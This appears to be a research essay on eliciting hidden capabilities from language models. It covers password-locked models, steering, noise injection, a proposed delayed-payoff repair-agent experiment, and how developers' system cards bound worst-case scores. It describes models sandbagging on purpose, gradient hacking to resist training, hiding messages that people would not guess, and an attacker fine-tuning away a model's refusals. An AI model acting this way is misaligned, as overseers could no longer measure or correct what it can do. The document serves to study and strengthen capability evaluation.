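*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared several methods on password-locked models and on a tougher version that also used circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is absent. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), fine-tuning and prompting could bring out the hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests newer methods on the same two kinds of model and describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

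Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering. Write *h* for the numbers that represent the model's internal state at some layer, and *v* for the direction, with length 1, that best separates its locked state from its unlocked state. Instead of adding a fixed amount along *v*, they set the position along it to its typical unlocked value, *t*:

h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed against circuit-breaking.

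The method has limited use for finding unknown abilities, because Le and colleagues measured the unlocked state by giving the model the password. An evaluator of a real model would need some other example of the model doing its best. But the experiments also show that the lock behaved like a switch controlling access to a skill the model already had. When Le and colleagues moved one model gradually from the locked state to the unlocked one, its accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then rose steeply.

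Noise injection needs neither demonstrations nor a password. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to a model's weights and tested it at about 100 noise levels with five random seeds. They then divided its best score by its score without noise. Noise normally makes a model worse, so this ratio should be close to 1. If the model is suppressing an ability, noise may damage the suppression before it damages the ability.

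Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 on school mathematics and 3.1 on questions about hazardous knowledge, compared with about 1.0 for the same models with the password. In another test, the prompt for the much larger Mistral Large included a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 mathematics problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model that solves two in three problems on average would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries.

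Later results have been much weaker. Taylor and colleagues used a variant of the method on Cedar and Oak and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Le and colleagues report that noise failed on all eleven of their locked models. Some large ratios may also overstate how much ability the noise recovered. If a model deliberately picks wrong answers and scores 5% on questions with four options, noise that makes it answer at random would raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 5, without recovering any hidden knowledge.

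Even a reliable version would probably not help the repair agent, because it isn't suppressing anything. It needs practice with a test harness, which random changes to its weights can't provide.

### How much early cost and late payoff the tasks contain

In Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, the model writes one answer and the grader scores it. Later steps in a mathematical solution do depend on earlier ones, but nothing in these tasks makes a good approach score worse than a bad one while the model is still learning the good one.

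Password locking makes it unlikely that a model will do worse when it first uses its hidden ability. When a locked model happens to write a program in its hidden, competent way, the program will probably work, because the rest of the skill is already there. In the earlier example with the simulation tool, this corresponds to a low *p*, the chance of choosing the tool, and a high *q*, the chance of then using it well. On-policy training reinforces such behaviour as soon as it appears. The tool that training undervalued had a low *q*, and nobody has yet built a locked model with a low *q*.

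The two agent tasks in the auditing game come nearest to testing delayed payoffs. In the capture-the-flag challenges, the model works through a command line and may have to inspect files or write a short script long before it finds the hidden string. In tic-tac-toe, the result comes at the end of the game and depends on every earlier move. In both tasks, a good first move helps little if the model's later moves are bad.

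But Taylor and colleagues unlocked these abilities with a demonstration of a complete solution, which shows the follow-up as well as the first move. Tic-tac-toe was even easier because the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way. A model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration, which probably explains most of Baobab's rise from 28% to 98%. An opponent that chose at random among equally good replies would have made a better test.

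In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to avoid rewarded behaviour, which kept reinforcement learning from raising their scores. Demonstrations, by contrast, have restored the performance of password-locked models.

These studies therefore do not test the repair agent's problem. Nobody has taken an agent with a known hidden strategy that fails at first and is rewarded late, trained it on rewards alone, and measured how much of the ability comes back.

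### An experiment with a delayed payoff

Such an experiment could reuse the numbers from the tool example. An agent has to repair small, automatically generated programs. If it starts editing immediately, it succeeds 40% of the time. It can also build a test harness first and then use it several times to find faults. This approach succeeds 90% of the time if every use of the harness goes right and always fails otherwise.

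The researchers would lock the agent with two passwords, one for choosing the harness and one for using it well. Without either, it would build a harness in 10% of rollouts and use it soundly in 10% of those. They could set these rates by mixing good and bad transcripts in the right proportions in the training data, and confirm them by sampling. The agent should then behave as follows:

| Password in the prompt | Behaviour | Success |
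|---|---|---|
| Neither | Seldom builds a harness, usually misuses it | 37% |
| Choice only | Always builds a harness, usually misuses it | 9% |
| Use only | Seldom builds a harness, uses it well | 45% |
| Both | Always builds a harness, uses it well | 90% |

The 9% is the harness's value under the current policy, Q^π, and the 90% is close to its value under the best policy, Q*. In an ordinary evaluation, the second number is unknown. The researchers would have to check that unlocking one ability doesn't unlock another, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often happened even when the abilities had different passwords.

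**Varying the failure rate and the delay.** The early failure rate depends on the mixture of transcripts. The delay depends on how many times the agent has to use the harness before the repair is complete. More uses would normally mean more failures, so the researchers would have to make each use more reliable. If each use has a chance *r* of being sound, the chance that all *N* uses are sound is r^N. To keep this at 10%, *r* has to be 10% for one use, 63% for five and 89% for twenty.

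The idealised calculation used for the simulation tool also gives a prediction for each case. The prediction depends on whether all the uses draw on one skill, such as reading the harness's error messages, or each use needs its own skill.

| Uses of the harness | Lowest rate of building one, if all uses need the same skill | Lowest rate, if each use needs a different skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
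| 5 | 4.7% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 1 in 7.6 million |

A longer delay helps in the middle column because each rollout with a harness gives the agent several chances to practise the same skill. In the last column, the agent has to improve twenty separate skills. Each starts out fairly reliable and so improves slowly, while training keeps making the harness rarer. Real tasks will fall in between. The experiment should include both versions, since the number of steps before the reward may predict very little by itself.

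A few successes might unlock a password-locked skill all at once, so the agent would skip the slow improvement that makes the harness vulnerable. To test this, the researchers would train a companion agent on the same mixture of transcripts, leaving out the good ones marked with a password. The companion would behave like the locked agent but lack the finished skill. They could estimate what it is able to learn by giving a copy plenty of guided practice. If reinforcement learning brought out the harness in the locked agent but not in the companion, password-locked models would be too easy a test for skills that a model still has to practise.

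Each agent would train without passwords, using GRPO on 100,000 rollouts in groups of eight. Its chance of using the harness well would start at 2%, 10% or 50%. At 50%, the harness succeeds 45% of the time and beats direct editing from the start, so training should reinforce it, and a failure would suggest a fault in the set-up. At 2%, about 180 groups would still contain a successful use of the harness if the starting rates held. In the chest experiment, 80 groups with a success gave a 90% chance of learning, so a failure here would suggest that training undervalued the harness, rather than that there were too few early successes.

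With one, five or twenty uses and both versions of the skill, there would be 15 combinations for each agent. Running each combination five times, to allow for luck, would take 150 runs for the two agents. That is feasible with small models, since Greenblatt and colleagues did about 4,000 training runs, although runs with an agent would take longer.

The researchers would repeat some of the runs with half the rollouts starting from an empty harness file, and others after fine-tuning the model on a few complete demonstrations. If these runs recovered the hidden ability and ordinary training didn't, poor exploration would be the cause, because the model is already known to have the ability. The researchers would also test an agent for which the harness never improves on direct editing, to see whether any of the methods produce gains when there is no hidden ability to find.

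Throughout each run, the researchers would record how often the agent builds a harness and how often it then succeeds, and test the final agent without passwords. The exact thresholds would probably not carry over to a frontier model, but the pattern might. If ordinary training recovered nearly all of the gap even from a 2% start and with twenty different skills to learn, that would be strong evidence that shared weights help agents learn undervalued actions in practice and that the idealised calculation is too pessimistic. If recovery dropped off when the chance of using the harness well was below 44%, the calculated break-even point, evaluators would have good reason to measure that chance before trusting a plateau.

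## What a score after training supports

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so an evaluator who gets a low score after training doesn't know how much of a hidden ability the training would have recovered. Josh Clymer's Redwood Research essay on when elicitation bounds risk sets out the argument for trusting such a score. Going through its claims one by one shows where a delayed payoff undermines the argument.

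### The argument for trusting the score

Clymer's argument rests on three claims:

1. If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming during training earns less reward.
3. Where underperforming earns less reward, training removes it.

Training doesn't have to eliminate underperformance entirely, because a small shortfall can fit within the *safety margin*, the distance between the measured score and the score that would cause concern.

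Clymer works through the argument only for sandbagging and expects similar arguments to rule out other causes of underperformance. The argument is fairly convincing for sandbagging, because a model that reasons its way to a deliberately poor answer will do better as soon as it drops that reasoning, and "do not sandbag" is a simple enough rule to learn from a few examples.

The repair agent, by contrast, has to learn a skill. In the proposed experiment, it succeeds 40% of the time by editing at once. Building a harness first would lower that to 9% now, or raise it to 90% after practice. The agent skips the harness in training just as it does in the test, so claim 1 holds. Claim 2 holds if we compare the agent with a practised one, since 40% is less than 90%. But on-policy training compares 40% with 9%, so skipping the harness earns more. Claims 2 and 3 therefore can't both be true in the same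 sense, as the argument requires. If the harness never appears in a rollout, claim 3 fails because training has nothing to compare.

Some evidence suggests that being able to sample an action isn't enough to make claim 3 true. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained agents to gather clinical information over several turns. When supervised training had left a rare gap in an agent's behaviour, being able to sample the missing action did not guarantee that reinforcement learning would repair the gap.

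Claim 1 can also fail if there are few tasks. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing, and a model that sandbags on only one of them. If that task is in the test set, training never addresses the sandbagging. The same thing happens to an honest agent if the only program large enough to need a harness is in the test set.

### Steering the model, and the failures that remain

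Clymer is partly responding to Evan Hubinger, who considers fine-tuning strong evidence of what a model can do. To fail on purpose after imitation training, a model would have to interfere with the training itself, called gradient hacking. For instance, it might arrange its reasoning so that any change to its goals made its performance collapse. That would take an advanced understanding of how it works, and Clymer suggests that adding noise to the model or training only parts of it might prevent this.

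Reinforcement learning is easier to thwart because the model chooses what to try. Hubinger responds that if a model avoids a strategy, people can ask it to use that strategy. They may not need further training if they can check that the model complied.

This works well for a strategy the model never samples, but less well for one it handles badly, because the repair agent would comply and still succeed only 9% of the time. Clymer's automated version handles the second case better. One model proposes strategies that people would suggest after long thought, and another checks whether the agent carried them out as competently as expected. If the work is suspiciously poor, the system alerts a person, who writes better actions for the agent to imitate. A harness full of bugs would trigger the alert even if quick edits scored higher. However, the method depends on somebody knowing what a good harness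 looks like.

The failures that worry Clymer more require no scheming, and the replies to them vary in strength.

When human methods suit a model badly, one option is to let reinforcement learning find the model's own. This brings back the exploration problem because, as Clymer points out, there may be too many methods to search. In his example, a model may be good at hiding messages with schemes that people would never guess.

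There may also be too few demonstrations. People can compensate by concentrating their effort, for example spending a week on an action that an agent produces in five minutes. The locked models needed only a handful of examples, but they had already fully learned the skill.

Underperformance on very few tasks may persist through training because it barely affects the average loss. A safety margin covers this if the risk depends on average performance. If a single success could do serious harm, the evaluator has to examine the tasks with the lowest scores one by one.

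The hardest case is an ability that comes from learning during the task. A model that has learned how to learn over days might also be able to learn over a month, even though nobody can train it on month-long tasks. Clymer is thinking of models with a recurrent memory, which are known to be hard to train over long sequences. So the evaluator could neither train the ability directly nor build a locked model that contains it, and would have to observe the model for about as long as the task lasts.

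In its separate analysis of sandbagging, Redwood Research is highly uncertain how hard prevention will be. It expects training to work easily in some domains and sees little hope in others.

### Who could use an ability that training missed

If 100,000 rollouts can't bring out an ability, perhaps nobody will ever encounter it, so missing it would do no harm, but that depends on who might use the ability.

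The objection is mostly right about **an outsider with the same training methods**. Clymer compares the two sides' labour and skill, and a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the likely lone attackers and is more skilled. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that evaluators may have advantages such as fine-tuning access or a version without safety training, but that open or leaked weights give attackers essentially the same advantages.

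Outsiders can still find a behaviour that the evaluator missed, simply because together they make more training runs. Suppose each full run has a 10% chance of learning the behaviour. An evaluator who runs training once has a 90% chance of missing it. If ten outsiders each train once in the same way, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 65%. The evaluator would need 29 failed runs to rule out a 10% chance per run with 95% confidence.

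The objection fails when an outsider has better demonstrations or more compute. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three cases: training that makes rare but reachable behaviours more common, training that changes how the model generates its attempts, and tasks that require new information or tools. An outsider who knows one crucial step can move a task from the third group to the first. A better training recipe can also help, as *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* showed.

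More compute also allows more attempts at the task itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their trained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code offline, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Methods also improve after the evaluation. Clymer doubts that any red team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods advance and respond to what it finds. Once the weights are public, repeating the test may still provide a warning, but the developer can't take the model back.

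**The model itself, choosing its strategy in a long deployment.** The objection is correct that a deployed model won't use a strategy it never chooses, but the evaluator trained a copy, and the original may behave differently. In the earlier tool example, training cuts the copy's use of the tool from 10% to 0.7%. The original still uses it 10% of the time and succeeds in 9% of those attempts, or about 9,000 successes in a million tasks. The evaluator should therefore report both versions' scores.

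A strategy that was never worthwhile in the test, such as the repair agent keeping notes for later repairs, can also become worthwhile in a long deployment. Zhai and colleagues therefore define an agent's capability boundary for a fixed number of interactions, as the set of problems it could solve at least once if it had unlimited attempts of that length. A boundary at 50 interactions therefore doesn't limit what the agent can do in 500.

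OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a supervised lab test in which Astra, working with up to 64 subagents and no expert hints, took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a web browser and turn them into a working exploit. The browser build lacked some production protections, and adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. A test with an eight-hour limit would have recorded a failure.

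### How evaluators estimate worst cases now

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that tests of an open-weight model should include changes a malicious party could feasibly make, such as fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagined an attacker who could collect specialist data and run large-scale reinforcement learning but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Besides the cybersecurity training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They also trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser. Many of its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it now rarely refused.

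The trained model still scored below OpenAI's o3 overall. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, and its safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about gpt-oss. The comparison is useful, but any error in the judgement of o3 would carry over to it.

The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. OpenAI adopted five of those seven, including all four that METR considered urgent. In those four, METR asked for training data closer to the test, results with more computing time per answer, a clearer description of the attacker, and refusal rates before and after training. None of the four concerned whether training had explored enough strategies. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make in 14 business days. METR also notes that it was not asked to consider actors with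 more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model and releases the result.

The 2026 system cards rely more on prompting. For Astra, OpenAI tested a variety of methods, including scaffolding and prompting, and describes the scores as a lower bound that fine-tuning or longer rollouts could exceed. A lower bound was enough to show that Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because it missed the threshold on all four relevant tests, but that conclusion requires an upper bound. On one of the tests, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and the card doesn't establish whether fine-tuning would close the gap.

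Refusals can lower a model's score, so on some biology tests OpenAI calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer. This raised one score from 63% to 90%. There is no equally simple adjustment for strategies that a model didn't try.

Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Mythos 5.1 saved during training, including a "helpful-only" one without the usual safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this had little effect on its conclusions. Red-teaming participants also found that the model rarely had novel ideas and converged on the same design however they prompted it. Anthropic lists this weakness in generating ideas among its reasons for judging the model to be below its higher chemical and biological threshold. But a few prompts can't show whether the model had no better ideas or only produced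 them rarely.

In their report on the auditing game for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluation task itself to remove possible sandbagging.

In the European Union, rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Developers can follow the Code of Practice or show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Appendix 3 of the Code (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches the abilities of the relevant misuse actors. It lists fine-tuning as one method, calls for enough computing power to repeat runs, and suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. Future of Life Institute's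 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practice of eight developers with these requirements.

Appendix 3 doesn't mention exploration, although the duty to minimise under-elicitation arguably covers it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe an exploration check either in their accounts of how they elicited these capabilities. Wallace and colleagues came closest, by counting how often the trained model browsed and how often browsing helped. They would also have needed the counts from earlier in the run to show whether training had discouraged browsing.

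### Three verdicts

The following cases use invented numbers.

**A short task with good coverage.** A model has to fix one fault in a small program, usually in about ten actions. It succeeds 12% of the time before training. After 50,000 rollouts, three separate runs score 61%, 62% and 63% on 400 new problems. Tool use stays steady, and adding demonstrations makes no difference. On comparable locked models, the same training recovers at least 90% of the performance lost to locking. The developer would add safeguards if the model's success rate reached 80%.

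The best run gained 51 points. If that is only 90% of the available gain, the true score is about 69%, and adding two standard errors raises it to 74%. The evaluator can claim that an outsider with similar methods would probably score no more than about 74% in a single attempt. The measured score is 17 points below the threshold, and the corrected score is still six points below it. The next test is pass@8, which is the score to compare with the threshold if it is meant to cover attackers who can retry.

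A network exercise takes about 150 commands. The model fails all 2,000 attempts before training, all 40,000 rollouts during training and all 300 attempts in the final test. No group of rollouts had mixed rewards, so the reward never changed the weights. If nothing else changed them, all 42,300 attempts came from the same model, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than about once in 14,000 attempts.

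That claim covers only the model as it stands. Because learning never began, the developer can't base a safety margin for what the model could learn on the zero, and shouldn't treat it as grounds for release. The next test is to divide the exercise into ten stages and start the model at each one. Suppose it completes nine of the stages 60% of the time and fails the other in all 200 attempts. If a demonstration raised that stage to 60% as well, the model would complete the whole exercise about 0.6% of the time, and 40,000 rollouts would contain about 240 successes. An outsider who knew how to do that one stage might then be able to train the model on the rest. The evaluator should supply the demonstration, train the model again and test it without help.

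In one task, the average score rises from 30% to 52% during training, which is still below the developer's threshold of 60%, while tool use falls from 18% of rollouts to 0.5%. In rollouts where the evaluator opens the tool call for the model, the success rate rises from 8% at the start of training to 21% at the end.

The evaluator can claim that the model solves about 52% of the problems, almost always without the tool. The eight-point gap below the threshold may cover measurement error, but it doesn't account for what the model could gain from a strategy that training abandoned while the model was still getting better at it. The next test is to return to a version saved before tool use fell and guide half the rollouts into using the tool. If success with the tool levels off well below 52% in several runs, and the tool doesn't solve problems that direct answers miss, the evaluator can keep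 the original score. If success with the tool reaches 75%, the first result was at least 23 points too low and the model is over the threshold.

The evaluator should also break the score down by type of problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, training on outcomes alone often improved the average result by shortening the dialogue, but it could make the agent less reliable in high-risk cases.

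### What to disclose

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for its High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders couldn't check how close gpt-oss had come. To let readers judge a bound, an evaluator should publish:

- the user the test represents, with the skills, data and budget that user is assumed to have
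- the threshold, when the developer set it, and how the evaluator calculated the safety margin
- the number of attempts and successes on each problem before training, and the expected number of successful groups
- the algorithm, reward, discount, step limit, group size, total rollouts and number of separate runs, including failed ones
- how often the model used each main tool or strategy throughout training, and how often it then succeeded
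- the share of rollouts that reached the step limit, and any benefits that would arrive after the end of an episode
- every demonstration, hint or partial solution the model received, with scores from tests without that help
- the scores of the untrained model and of the best saved version, for one attempt and for many
- how much the same method recovered on models with a known hidden ability, and whether that ability needed practice
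- the date of the test, and what would lead the developer to repeat it

Some of these details could help an attacker. For dangerous tasks, the evaluator can publish a general description of the strategies and give the full record to an independent reviewer.
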